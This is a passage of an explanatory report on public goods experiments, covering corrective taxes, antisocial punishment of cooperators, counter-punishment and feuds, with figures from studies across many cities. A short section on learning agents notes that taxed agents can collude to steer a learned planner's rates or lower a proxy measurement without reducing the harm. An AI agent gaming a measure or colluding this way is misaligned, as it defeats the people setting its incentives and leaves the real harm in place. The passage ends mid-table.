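# Antisocial punishment, collusion and the gaming of sanctions and taxes by learning agents

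## How are taxes and punishments meant to correct incentives?

An incentive correction is a tax, fine, reward or punishment that changes agents' payoffs so that each agent's private interest matches the common interest. Examples include carbon taxes, parking fines and the shunning of strike-breakers. All of them respond to an externality, which is an effect on other people that the person who causes it neither pays for nor earns from. Suppose a factory owner saves 20 euros by tipping a tonne of waste into a river, and the waste costs the fishermen downstream 50 euros. The owner gains, but the owner and fishermen together lose 30 euros.

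The textbook remedy is a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax equal to the harm the action does to others. It is named after Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist who argued for it in the early twentieth century. With a tax of 50 euros a tonne, the owner ends up 30 euros worse off for each tonne tipped, which equals the joint loss, and will keep tipping only where the saving exceeds the damage. This works even if the owner doesn't care about the fishermen, but someone must be able to measure the harm and collect the tax. Where no such authority exists, people sometimes enforce cooperation through peer punishment, giving up some of their own payoff to reduce another person's.

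### The public goods game

In a public goods game each player may contribute to a pot that benefits all, though keeping one's tokens always pays the individual more. The standard version has four players with 20 tokens each. For every token that anyone contributes, each of the four players receives 0.4 tokens. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ tokens, then

payoff of *i* = 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄)

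Each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, who loses 0.6. If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, each ends with 32, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A free rider, a player who contributes little or nothing but shares in what others provide, can do even better. Someone who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute theirs ends with 44. Whatever the others do, contributing all 20 tokens returns only 8 and leaves a player with 12 fewer tokens than keeping them would, so players who care only about their own earnings will contribute nothing.

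The corrective tax here is 1.2 per withheld token, because withholding a token deprives each of the other three players of 0.4. With this tax, a player who contributes a token still gives up 0.6 but saves 1.2, for a net gain of 0.6. Any tax above 0.6 would get a selfish player to contribute, but a tax of 1.2 also makes the player's net gain equal to the group's gain from the token, which is 0.6 (leaving aside what happens to the revenue).

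*The nature of human altruism*, by Fehr and Fischbacher, reports that people typically contribute 40 to 60 percent of their tokens when they play once, but that contributions fall to rather low levels over ten anonymous rounds. Fehr and Fischbacher explain that many people match what they expect others to contribute, but only in part. In their illustration, players who expect others to contribute 80 percent of their tokens contribute 50 percent on average. After seeing this, they expect 50 percent and contribute about 30, and contributions keep falling. In theory, a small minority of selfish players is enough to make zero contributions the only equilibrium, even when a clear majority would cooperate if others did. Correcting the incentives of that minority might therefore sustain cooperation among the rest.

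### The four-point condition

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round, in which players see each other's contributions and can buy punishment points against one another. In the standard design, each point costs the punisher one token and removes three from the target.

Let *F* be the number of points that a player expects to receive after contributing nothing, and *C* the number after contributing all 20 tokens. Contributing costs 12 tokens net and saves the player 3*F* − 3*C* tokens in punishment. It pays only if

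3 × (*F* − *C*) ≥ 12, that is, *F* − *C* ≥ 4

A free rider must expect at least four more penalty points than a contributor to lose the incentive to free ride. The two choices have equal payoffs at exactly four, and contributing has the higher payoff above four.

The incentive to contribute depends on the difference between the punishment free riders expect and the punishment contributors expect. If contributors go unpunished, four points on a free rider are enough to cancel the gain from free riding. If contributors expect two points, free riders must expect six. Experiments in many countries have found that people do punish cooperators. Suppose that everyone receives five points regardless of what they contributed. Then *F* equals *C*, and free riding is still 12 tokens ahead, just as in the game without punishment, but each player has lost 15 tokens to punishment and an average of 5 more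 on the points they bought. The incentive to contribute therefore can't be inferred from the total amount of punishment in a group without knowing who receives it.

The number four comes from dividing the 12 tokens by the three that each point removes. If a point removed only one token, free riders would have to expect twelve more points than contributors, and few people would pay for that many. In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied both the cost and the impact of punishment and found that cooperation lasted only when the cost was low and the impact was high.

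Even well-aimed punishment immediately reduces the group's total payoff. Four punishment points remove 16 tokens, 4 from the punishers and 12 from the target, whereas one more full contribution adds only 12 tokens to the group's total. The group therefore loses if the punishment makes one player cooperate for only a single round. It can gain if the target keeps contributing afterwards, or if the threat of punishment keeps others contributing.

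### The baseline result

Under standard economic assumptions, punishment should not deter free riding. Punishing costs money and brings the punisher nothing in a final round, so selfish players will not punish, and free riders who foresee this have nothing to fear. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested that prediction with 112 students in Zurich. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in groups of four. Some groups ("partners") stayed together, while the experimenters reshuffled the others ("strangers") every round. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

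| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the partners contributed everything. Without it, 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing.

The experiment did not use the one-for-three exchange. Each point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round, and points grew dearer the more of them a punisher gave to one person, from one token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten. The incentive is nonetheless easy to check. When the other three contribute everything, three points cut a free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, below the 32 of an unpunished contributor. Partners who fell 14 to 20 tokens short of the others' average received 6.8 points on average,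 well over what was necessary. (Evenly spread punishment is not quite neutral under a percentage rule, because 10 percent of 44 is more than 10 percent of 32. It narrows the gap but cannot reverse it.)

Players who contributed more than the average received far fewer punishment points, and the number did not depend significantly on how far above the average they were. Most players who were punished for contributing less than all their tokens raised their contribution in the next round. Among partners, 89 percent did so, by 4.6 tokens on average, and among strangers 78 percent did, by 3.8. Punishment was also wasteful, and at first groups earned less with it than without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, but strangers did so only in the last two rounds. In the final round, the gains were roughly 20 percent for partners and 10 percent for strangers.

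Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment used the one-for-three exchange, according to Macmillan's textbook illustration, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. Sigmund reports in *Punish or perish?* that players played six rounds without punishment and six with it, and never met the same person twice. As in the 2000 experiment, contributions fell without punishment and rose with it. Strangers' contributions in the 2000 experiment finished at 12.3 tokens out of 20, so Sigmund overstates the results when he says of both experiments that contributions quickly reach almost 100 percent even among players who will never meet again. He adds that average income in the 2002 experiment was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in those without.

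The baseline success is real, but the conditions favoured punishment. In the 2000 experiment, players learned how many punishment points they had received but not who had assigned them, so they could not target their punishers in return. According to the review *Punishment*, most studies that report a benefit from punishment prevent its targets from retaliating. A meta-analysis covering 18 societies also found signs that journals favour positive results.

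### Who pays for the punishing?

Punishment that raises contributions is itself a public good, because it benefits everyone in the group, including members who never bought a punishment point. This invites second-order free riding, which means benefiting from punishment that others pay for without punishing anyone. A second-order free rider may still contribute fully to the original public good. In a group with one free rider and three contributors, each contributor would rather that the other two bought the four punishment points.

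Sigmund considers the problem in evolutionary terms, where strategies that earn more spread. In a population where everyone contributes and punishes, a few free riders cannot spread, because everyone punishes them. Players who contribute but never punish do exactly as well as the punishers when there is nobody to punish, so their numbers can grow by chance. Whenever a few free riders appear, the non-punishers do better than the punishers because they don't pay to punish. Eventually too few punishers remain to hold free riders in check, and free riders displace both kinds of contributor. Punishing the non-punishers as well leads to the same problem with players who skip that second round of punishment, and Sigmund notes that experiments have failed to find people punishing non-punishers.

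Punishment is also hard to establish in a population of free riders, because a few punishers would have to punish nearly everybody, which would ruin them and barely affect the rest. Rewards have a similar problem, since somebody has to pay for them. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, report a widespread view that second-order free riders are among the biggest obstacles to the evolutionary stability of both punishing and rewarding.

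People still pay to punish, even when the offence has cost them nothing. Fehr and Fischbacher describe a game in which an onlooker could spend money to punish somebody who had shared too little with another player. Each unit spent again took three from the person punished. When the sharer gave away less than half, 55 percent of onlookers punished. A program that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff will not have whatever motive drives these onlookers unless its designers supply it or training happens to produce it.

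### Learning agents and planners

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour from experience to raise its reward. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes the policy step by step, making actions that led to more reward than expected more likely and others less likely. The agent is usually trained to increase the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for somewhat less. In a public goods game, the reward would be the payoff from the formula above, minus any punishment or tax. A language model that plays the game using earlier rounds in its prompt also adapts, but its parameters stay fixed, so this is a different kind of learning.

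The four-point condition applies to such an agent with one change. A human player can read the rules and anticipate punishment, but a reinforcement learner that starts from scratch has to try both free riding and contributing often enough to detect the difference in reward between them. If punishment is rare, late or erratic, the agent may never detect the difference, even when the rules create one. When several agents learn at once, the difference also keeps changing, because the punishers are changing their policies too.

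Many systems leave the correction of incentives to a planner, a human or learned authority that sets taxes or penalties to serve a social objective such as total income. Players then no longer have to decide each round whether to pay for enforcement, which removes the second-order problem for them. A learned planner is itself a reinforcement learner, with tax rates as its actions and the social objective as its reward. It has to infer how agents respond to a tax rate from their behaviour, so agents can influence future taxes by changing how they behave now.

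Taxes and punishments can fail in four main ways. Punishment can fall on the wrong target, most plainly in antisocial punishment, where the person punished contributed at least as much as the punisher. Those punished can retaliate, so that enforcing cooperation costs more than the price of the punishment points. Taxed agents can evade the tax by changing the timing, form or appearance of what they do, or can steer the planner, alone or in collusion, towards rates that suit them. Finally, where the penalty depends on a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for the harm, an agent can lower the measurement without reducing the harm.

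## How often do people punish cooperators, and what does it do to cooperation?

Each punishment point that contributors expect raises the number that free riders must expect before contributing pays. Contributors receive a fair share of the points even in places where punishment works well. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, reviewed their own and other researchers' experiments and found that about 20 percent or more of punishments hit people who had contributed more than their group's average. In their own experiment at Brown University in the United States, players carried out 129 acts of punishment during three rounds in which they could punish anyone. Above-average contributors were the targets of 28 percent of these acts, and people who had contributed everything were the targets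 of 11 percent. (Ertan and colleagues caution that so few rounds may give unusually high figures.)

They also estimated how this affected incentives. As in the standard game, a player gained a net 0.60 by keeping one dollar instead of contributing it. A below-average contributor who gave one dollar less received 0.89 more in punishment, and so lost 0.29 overall. An above-average contributor who gave one dollar less avoided 0.38 in punishment, and so gained 0.98 overall. Punishment therefore encouraged low contributors to give more and high contributors to give less. These estimates are rough and lose statistical significance under an alternative method.

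### Sixteen cities

The main evidence on how much this varies comes from *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), which reports the same experiment run with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The students in every city were of similar age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families and were mostly strangers to each other. They played the standard game in fixed groups, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each player could assign up to ten punishment points to each other group member, at the one-for-three rate. Players saw what everyone had contributed but never learned who had punished them.

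Average contributions in seven of the cities were as follows:

| | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, with at least weak statistical significance, and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind, all from the United States and Western Europe, had always found an increase. Students in Boston and Muscat contributed about the same amount without punishment but differed by eight tokens with it. Melbourne had the lowest contributions of all the cities without punishment and the largest increase with it.

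The cities differed only slightly in how heavily students punished those who had contributed less than they had. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens on anyone who fell 11 to 20 tokens short of their own contribution. If three contributors did this to the same free rider, they would assign about eight points, twice the four needed to cancel the gain from free riding. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which was almost absent in some and as harsh as the punishment of free riders in others.

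Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions. The rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean that ranking the cities by antisocial punishment gave the exact reverse of ranking them by contributions. Some of the samples were small, though. The observation counts in Fu and Putterman's *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* show 152 students in Samara but only 44, or eleven groups, in Athens.

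### Does antisocial punishment cause the low contributions?

Herrmann and colleagues also compared 273 individual groups, holding constant each group's first-round contributions and how much it punished free riders. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment was associated with 2.25 fewer tokens in average contributions over the remaining nine rounds. When they compared only groups from the same city, the figure fell to 1.26, so differences between cities explain only part of the association. Each additional point of punishment for free riders was associated with about half a token more in average contributions.

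These are correlations, because the experimenters did not decide which groups would suffer antisocial punishment. Low contributions might provoke it, or both might have a common cause. At least some of the difference in contributions seems to have been there from the start. In cities where students contributed little in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been punished, they later spent more on antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

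The evidence that antisocial punishment makes its victims contribute less in the next round is surprisingly weak. In their review *Homo homini lupus?*, Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out that victims cut their contributions in only four of the 16 cities: Bonn, Minsk, Samara and Istanbul. They suggest that victims who don't know who punished them may assume that it was a cooperator and that they deserved it.

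Antisocial punishment may do more of its damage by weakening the effect of ordinary punishment. Fu and Putterman divided the cities into the eight with the least antisocial punishment and the eight with the most. Each punishment point from a higher contributor raised a player's next contribution by 0.93 tokens in the first eight cities, but by only 0.44 in the other eight. Herrmann and colleagues likewise found that in cities with more antisocial punishment, players who had contributed less than their group's average raised their contributions less after being punished (rank correlation −0.87).

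The four-point condition gives a simple reason for this, since a free rider who starts to contribute avoids fewer punishment points where contributors also expect to be punished. Herrmann and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people in some cities feel less ashamed when punished for contributing little. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

### Is the definition too broad?

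The definition counts punishment as antisocial whenever the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Suppose four players contribute 0, 3, 17 and 20 tokens. If the player who gave nothing punishes the player who gave 3, this counts as antisocial, although the target is almost a free rider. If the player who gave 20 punishes the player who gave 17, it does not count, although 17 is well above the group's average of 10. If two players who both gave nothing punished each other, both punishments would count as antisocial.

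Fu and Putterman therefore tried a different measure, perverse punishment, which is punishment of someone who contributed at least the group's average. The comparison between cities hardly changed. Cities where a large share of punishment was antisocial also had a large share of perverse punishment, with a correlation of 0.93. The choice of definition made more difference to the effects on individual players. The next table gives the change in a player's next contribution, in tokens, for each punishment point received, across all 16 cities:

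| | Punisher had contributed more | Punisher had contributed the same or less |
|---|---|---|
| Target below the group's average | +0.62 | +0.23 |
| Target at or above the group's average | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.37 |

All the punishment in the right-hand column is antisocial by Herrmann and colleagues' definition, but some of it raised contributions. When low contributors punished other low contributors, the targets gave more in the next round, although the increase was smaller than when a higher contributor punished them. Antisocial punishment was harmful when the target had contributed at least the average and the punisher had contributed no more than the target.

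Part of this pattern would appear even without punishment, because the highest contributors in a group tend to give less in the next round and the lowest tend to give more. After adjusting for this, a point of perverse punishment still lowered the target's contribution by 0.20 tokens across all 16 cities. In the eight cities with the least antisocial punishment, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

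A broad definition could also exaggerate the differences between cities, because groups with many low contributors give them more chances to punish each other. In the eight most antisocial cities, 11.8 percent of all opportunities to punish involved a below-average contributor who had given at least as much as the potential punisher, compared with 5.8 percent in the other eight. But students in the most antisocial cities also took more of these opportunities, 28.5 percent compared with 16.5 percent, so the number of opportunities doesn't explain the whole difference.

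*Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) examined how punishment varied with the number of tokens the target contributed, regardless of what the punisher or the rest of the group gave. People who contributed more received less punishment in 14 of the 16 cities, and there was no significant relationship in the other two, Riyadh and Muscat. Even players who contributed nothing punished full contributors less often than they punished other non-contributors.

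This suggests that people in these cities don't mainly punish generosity, but punishment may still not have given selfish players there a reason to contribute. Under the four-point condition, contributing 20 tokens has to save a player at least four points, or 0.2 points per token. If it saves less than that, free riding is still more profitable, even where contributors are punished less than free riders.

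### Why would anyone punish a cooperator?

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely explanation for antisocial punishment in most cities. Cooperators do most of the punishing, so a free rider who has just lost tokens may try to punish them in return. Because punishment was anonymous, the free rider had to guess who was responsible. Across all the cities, players who received more punishment in one round gave out more antisocial punishment in the next. Individually, seven cities showed this effect clearly and two weakly, while in the other seven it was not significant.

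In *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021), researchers at the University of Haifa point out that these are mostly not the cities where the revenge account would predict an effect. The effect was significant in only two of the eight cities with low or moderate contributions and high antisocial punishment (Samara and Seoul), but it was significant in five cities with high contributions and little antisocial punishment. The researchers then ran an experiment with 192 Israeli students. Some stayed in the same group for six rounds with punishment, and the others never met the same person twice. If low contributors punish high contributors in revenge, there should be less antisocial punishment among strangers, because whoever punished the low contributors is no longer in their group.

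The researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions. Players in both conditions also did not punish cooperators more after receiving more punishment in the previous round. These results count against revenge as a general explanation, but the comparison between conditions is weak. All the strangers in a session mixed with each other, so that condition had only five independent observations, too few to detect a moderate difference. Revenge also fits the researchers' reanalysis of the data from Zurich, in which players who had just been punished were 14 percentage points more likely to punish only high contributors. Experiments in which players can strike back at a known punisher test revenge more directly.

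People may also punish cooperators to come out ahead of others. With the one-for-three exchange, the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target for each point. Sylwester and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which people punish cooperators to compete for status. If they are right, antisocial punishment should disappear when a point costs the punisher as much as it costs the target, and they report that it did in a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher.

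Egas and Riedl got a different result. Antisocial punishment made up 28 percent of all acts of punishment in their experiment when each unit spent on punishing removed three from the target, and 22.3 and 18.5 percent in two conditions where punishing cost as much as it removed. It still made up 13 percent when punishing cost three times as much as it removed. In an American experiment by Carpenter, free riders who punished cooperators did not respond to the price. Concern for relative payoffs may explain some antisocial punishment, but it can't explain why people punish when doing so puts them further behind their targets.

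People may also punish cooperators because they dislike being morally outdone. One student in the Brown experiment severely punished someone who had contributed everything. Ertan and colleagues report that, in the debriefing, the student said being morally outdone is unpleasant and makes people want to retaliate. This one student's account is the only direct testimony in these studies.

A preference for conformity would lead people to punish anyone who departs from what they regard as normal, in either direction. The Haifa researchers sorted players by whom they had punished over the whole game. In Haifa, about a third never punished, and about a third punished only people who had contributed less than they had. Another third or so, whom the researchers call "norm-keepers", punished both lower and higher contributors. Just 3 to 5 percent punished only cooperators.

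When they applied the same categories to the 2008 data, norm-keepers made up 10 percent of the students in Boston and 55 percent in Athens. Another 21 percent in Athens either never punished or punished only low contributors. By subtraction, about a quarter of the Athens students must have punished only cooperators. The norm-keeper category is very wide. It would include a player who often punishes free riders and takes revenge on a cooperator once, as well as a player who punishes at random.

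Finally, some people may punish cooperators to make them contribute even more. A player who gives 5 tokens and punishes someone who gives 8 might want everyone else to give 20. Fu and Putterman found that contributions did rise when low contributors punished other low contributors. But punishers cannot have been seeking a larger contribution from the target in the 11 percent of punishments at Brown where the target had already contributed everything.

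These last three explanations differ on who should receive the most antisocial punishment. If people resent do-gooders or want conformity, the most generous players should receive the most. If people want to raise contributions, the most generous should receive the least, because they have the least room to improve. Herrmann and colleagues found that in most cities antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose, which supports the explanation that people punish to raise contributions. In Haifa, however, players punished others more the further those players' contributions were from their own, whether higher or lower, which supports the conformity explanation. Probably no single motive explains antisocial punishment everywhere.

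### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues compared the students' behaviour with two national indicators. The first measures norms of civic cooperation, using the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of residents how justifiable they find tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport. The second is an index of the rule of law, based on factors such as the quality of the police and courts and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with weaker civic norms and a weaker rule of law, and each indicator remained significant when the analysis included both. Punishment of free riders was heavier where civic norms were stronger, but it had no significant relationship with the rule of law.

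Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people who trust the courts and police may shun revenge, and that informal punishment may work best where formal enforcement also works. But their analysis compared only 15 countries (Zurich and St. Gallen are both in Switzerland), using nearly 20,000 observations of students' punishment decisions. Its measures of uncertainty allowed for similarities among students in the same group, but not for everything else that students in the same country share, so the evidence on national institutions is much weaker than one would expect from the number of observations.

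Antisocial punishment was also related to several other national measures, including how collectivist a society is. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist societies may be more inclined to see the strangers in an experiment as outsiders. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* develops the similar idea that people are less likely to punish cooperators they see as members of their own group. Sixteen samples are too few to tell reliably which of these national differences matters.

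Fu and Putterman, like Andrews, reanalysed data from the same 1,120 students, so their work tests the interpretation of the 2008 results but doesn't replicate them. *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports new data that show a different pattern. In public goods games that people played only once, cooperation was higher in the United States and Britain than in Morocco and Turkey, but peer punishment was similar in all four countries. Most of the difference in cooperation came from differences in what people expected others to contribute.

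The two sets of results could both be right, because people who play only once can't take revenge, and no pattern of punishment can build up as it can over ten rounds. But the newer study weakens the idea that people in some countries arrive at the laboratory already more inclined to punish cooperators. It also fits the finding that cities with heavy antisocial punishment had low contributions before the punishing began.

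### Letting groups vote on who may be punished

Making punishment more expensive reduces the share of punishment that falls on cooperators, but in Egas and Riedl's experiment cooperation also broke down. A better remedy would protect contributors while keeping punishment of free riders as cheap and effective as before.

Ertan and colleagues tested such a remedy with 160 Brown students in 40 groups of four. In separate votes, each group decided whether members could punish people who contributed less than the average, exactly the average, or more than the average. A proposal needed more yes votes than no votes to pass, and the resulting rule applied for the next six or eight rounds, until the group voted again. Punishers paid 0.25 dollars to remove one dollar from the target, somewhat less than in the standard design. Half the groups first played three rounds without punishment and three in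 which they could punish anyone, while the other half voted before playing any rounds.

In 160 group votes, no group allowed punishment of above-average contributors. Groups voted 98 times to allow punishment of below-average contributors only, and 56 times to ban all punishment. In the other six votes, they allowed punishment of average contributors, either alone or together with low contributors. The published version, *Who to punish?* (2009), reports that groups were reluctant to allow any punishment at first, but gradually moved towards punishing low contributors. By the final vote, nearly all groups allowed it.

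The groups all decided against allowing punishment of high contributors, but individual students voted to allow it 111 times out of 640, or 17 percent of the time. If every student had voted yes with that probability, independently of the others, a majority for it would have formed in only about three of the 160 votes. Majority voting therefore didn't need to change anyone's mind to stop a minority from doing damage that its members could easily have done alone.

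Seventeen groups first played with unrestricted punishment and later voted to allow punishment only of low contributors. After the vote, contributions rose in 14 groups, fell in two and stayed the same in one, and total earnings rose relative to the maximum possible. In pairs of unequal contributors, the lower contributor earned more 72 percent of the time with unrestricted punishment, but only 35 percent of the time after the vote. Before the restriction, above-average contributors gained 0.60 from keeping a dollar and another 0.38 from the punishment they avoided by doing so. The restriction removed only the 0.38, so it did not give them a reason to contribute more.

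The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the restriction itself. The rounds with unrestricted punishment always came before the vote, so players had more experience afterwards. Groups also chose their own rules, and a group that chooses to punish only low contributors may be more cooperative to begin with. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to impose the same rule on some groups without a vote.

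All the voters were also students at one American university. In Athens, 55 percent of students punished in both directions. If the same share voted to allow punishment of high contributors, at least three members of a four-person group would vote for it in roughly four votes out of ten. People who punish cooperators on impulse during a game might still vote against allowing it, but we can't tell from the Brown results whether they would. The vote is most likely to protect cooperators where antisocial punishers are already a minority.

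What people vote on also matters. *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* compared punishments that one player could carry out alone with punishments that needed the support of a majority or of everyone. Requiring agreement prevents a single player from punishing a high contributor. But contributions were highest when players could punish alone, lower when they needed a majority and lowest when they needed unanimity, because groups often failed to agree. At Brown, groups voted only on who could be punished, and any member could then punish a free rider alone.

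An authority can also protect high contributors by taking the choice of whom to punish away from players. Ertan and colleagues describe a mechanism, tested by Falkinger, Fehr and others in 2000, that taxes people who contribute less than the average and subsidises those who contribute more. The taxes and subsidies are large enough that even selfish players do best by contributing the efficient amount. Like any corrective tax, the mechanism needs an authority that can observe what each player contributes.

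## What happens when the punished can strike back?

In most of the experiments described so far, including those in the 16 cities, punishment was anonymous, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess whom to target. Outside the laboratory, people often know who reported them or stopped speaking to them. Counter-punishment, or retaliation, means punishing someone because they punished first. It can undo peer punishment when a free rider finds out which contributors punished them and retaliates. Other contributors who see or expect this then leave free riders alone, so free riding becomes safe again.

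Retaliation makes punishing more expensive. In the standard design, a point of punishment costs the punisher one token, or four if the target retaliates with a point in return. If the target retaliates a quarter of the time, the average cost is 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 tokens, so a contributor who buys the four points needed to cancel the gain from free riding expects to pay 7 tokens instead of 4. Second-order free riding also becomes more tempting, because anyone who leaves the punishing to others avoids the retaliation too.

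Retaliation and the threat of it cause two losses. The first is the tokens that players destroy. If a free rider answers four punishment points with four more, the group loses 32 tokens instead of 16, and the free rider must then contribute fully for three rounds, not two, before the group comes out ahead. The second is that the threat deters some players from punishing at all, which shows up only in lower contributions. Counting acts of retaliation therefore understates the problem, since there would be none to count if the threat deterred every punisher.

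Retaliating also costs the free rider tokens, so a selfish player would do it only to prevent later punishment. Four points of retaliation cost four tokens, while two points of punishment cost their target six, so preventing just two points of later punishment would more than cover the expense.

### The first experiments

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, tested the idea by adding a third stage to the Zurich design of 2000. After the punishment stage, players learned how many punishment points each group member had given them and could pay to assign points to those members in return. Only players who had been punished could act in this stage, so contributors couldn't delay punishing a free rider until it was too late for the free rider to retaliate. Players received new identification numbers every round, which made it hard to target the same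 person in later rounds.

Cooperation broke down when targets could punish back. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and targets answered about a quarter of the punishments they received. Groups earned less than groups that could not punish, even though most people in the latter were free riding. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts, Conte and colleagues, 2016) summarises these results, reporting that contributions with counter-punishment were lower than with punishment alone but higher than with neither. Earnings were highest without punishment, lower with punishment alone and lowest with counter-punishment. Groups with counter-punishment therefore lost more to punishment than they gained from the extra contributions.

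An earlier version of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), gives figures for strangers, whom the experimenter reassigned to new groups every round. In the last round, they contributed 3.1 tokens when both punishment and counter-punishment were allowed, and 1.8 when neither was. Students in a comparison session with punishment but no counter-punishment contributed 9.3 tokens in the last round. When strangers counter-punished, just over half returned exactly as many points as they had received, and 13 percent returned more.

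The averages over all ten rounds are weaker evidence of harm than the collapse by the final round. Contributions in the three sessions with counter-punishment averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 tokens, or 5.0 overall (the paper prints a pooled mean of 3.77, which does not follow from its session figures). The same students averaged 3.6 tokens without punishment. In the comparison session, punishment raised contributions from 6.9 to 10.4 tokens, which is proportionally not much larger than the increase with counter-punishment.

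*Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) separates two ways players can respond when they see how others punish. They can take revenge on whoever punished them, or they can more usefully punish someone who spared a free rider or punished a cooperator. In Rennes, 120 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, and most conditions included a second punishment stage. In one condition, players learned only who had punished them, which allowed revenge. In another, they learned about all punishments except those aimed at themselves, so they had to guess whom to take revenge on. In a third, they learned about all punishments.

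Players took revenge, and this lowered contributions. They also punished people who had failed to punish others, something Sigmund says experiments have failed to find. Punishing non-punishers raised contributions, but by less than revenge lowered them, and when players could see everything, the second stage reduced both contributions and earnings. In a final condition with five punishment stages in every round, average earnings fell below what players would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each condition had only six groups, but the results point in the same direction as Nikiforakis's.

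But less punishment does not always lead to more free riding. Andrighetto and colleagues describe a one-round game by Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis in which one player could take money from another, and an onlooker could punish the taker. When takers could punish the onlooker in return, many did, and onlookers punished much less. Yet takers were no more selfish than when they could not punish back. People who play only once cannot learn how rarely onlookers punish, so less punishment may lead to more free riding only when the game is repeated.

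### Feuds

A second punishment stage allows one act of revenge per round, but a feud, in which both sides keep retaliating, needs more opportunities. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) did not fix the number of punishment stages. After each stage, players saw who had punished whom, and another stage followed if anyone had bought a punishment point and further punishment was still possible. Players kept the same ID numbers for all 30 rounds, so they could continue a feud from one round to the next.

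The experiment compared ten of these groups, all students in Melbourne, with ten groups that had no punishment and ten that had a single anonymous punishment stage. Averages per player and round over the last 15 rounds were as follows:

| | Contribution | Points assigned | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | – | 22.7 |
| One anonymous stage | 14.8 | 0.29 | 27.7 |
| Open-ended punishment | 12.5 | 0.80 | 24.3 |

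Players with open-ended punishment earned 3.4 tokens less than players with one anonymous stage. Each token of average contributions adds 0.6 tokens to average earnings and each punishment point subtracts four, so extra punishment accounts for about 2.0 tokens of the difference and lower contributions for about 1.3. Compared with having no punishment, higher contributions added 4.8 tokens per player, but punishment removed 3.2 of them. The remaining gain was not statistically significant and showed no sign of growing over time.

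Most of the heavy punishment came from two groups that fell into long feuds. The typical group did not punish noticeably more than groups with the anonymous stage, and earnings did not differ significantly between these two conditions. With only ten groups in each condition, the experiment is better evidence that feuds can ruin some groups than that retaliation harms every group. Players did hold back in the first stage, punishing free riders significantly less than they did when punishment was anonymous.

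Feuds were rare in an earlier ten-round experiment by the same two researchers because, according to Andrighetto and colleagues, players adopted strategies that avoided them. Players who kept the same numbers became much less willing to punish free riders, and contributions and earnings declined. Feuds start more easily when group members benefit unequally from the public good, presumably because they disagree about how much each should contribute.

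### Experiments in which cooperation survived

Further opportunities to punish can also help. *In Broad Daylight* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015) tested eight versions of the game with 324 Brown University students, each lasting 15 rounds at the one-for-three rate. The versions differed in what players learned about punishment, whether they kept the same numbers and whether they had a second punishment stage. Without a second stage, players who wanted to hit back had to wait until after the next round's contributions.

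| What players learned | Second stage | Contribution | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New numbers every round** | | | |
| Not who punished | No | 14.5 | 26.6 |
| Who punished them | Yes | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Who punished them, with a record of past rounds | Yes | 13.7 | 26.6 |
| Who punished them in the previous round | No | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| **Same numbers throughout** | | | |
| Not who punished | No | 14.0 | 25.5 |
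| Who punished whom | Yes | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| Who punished whom, with a record of past rounds | Yes | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| Who punished whom in past rounds | No | 16.7 | 28.3 |

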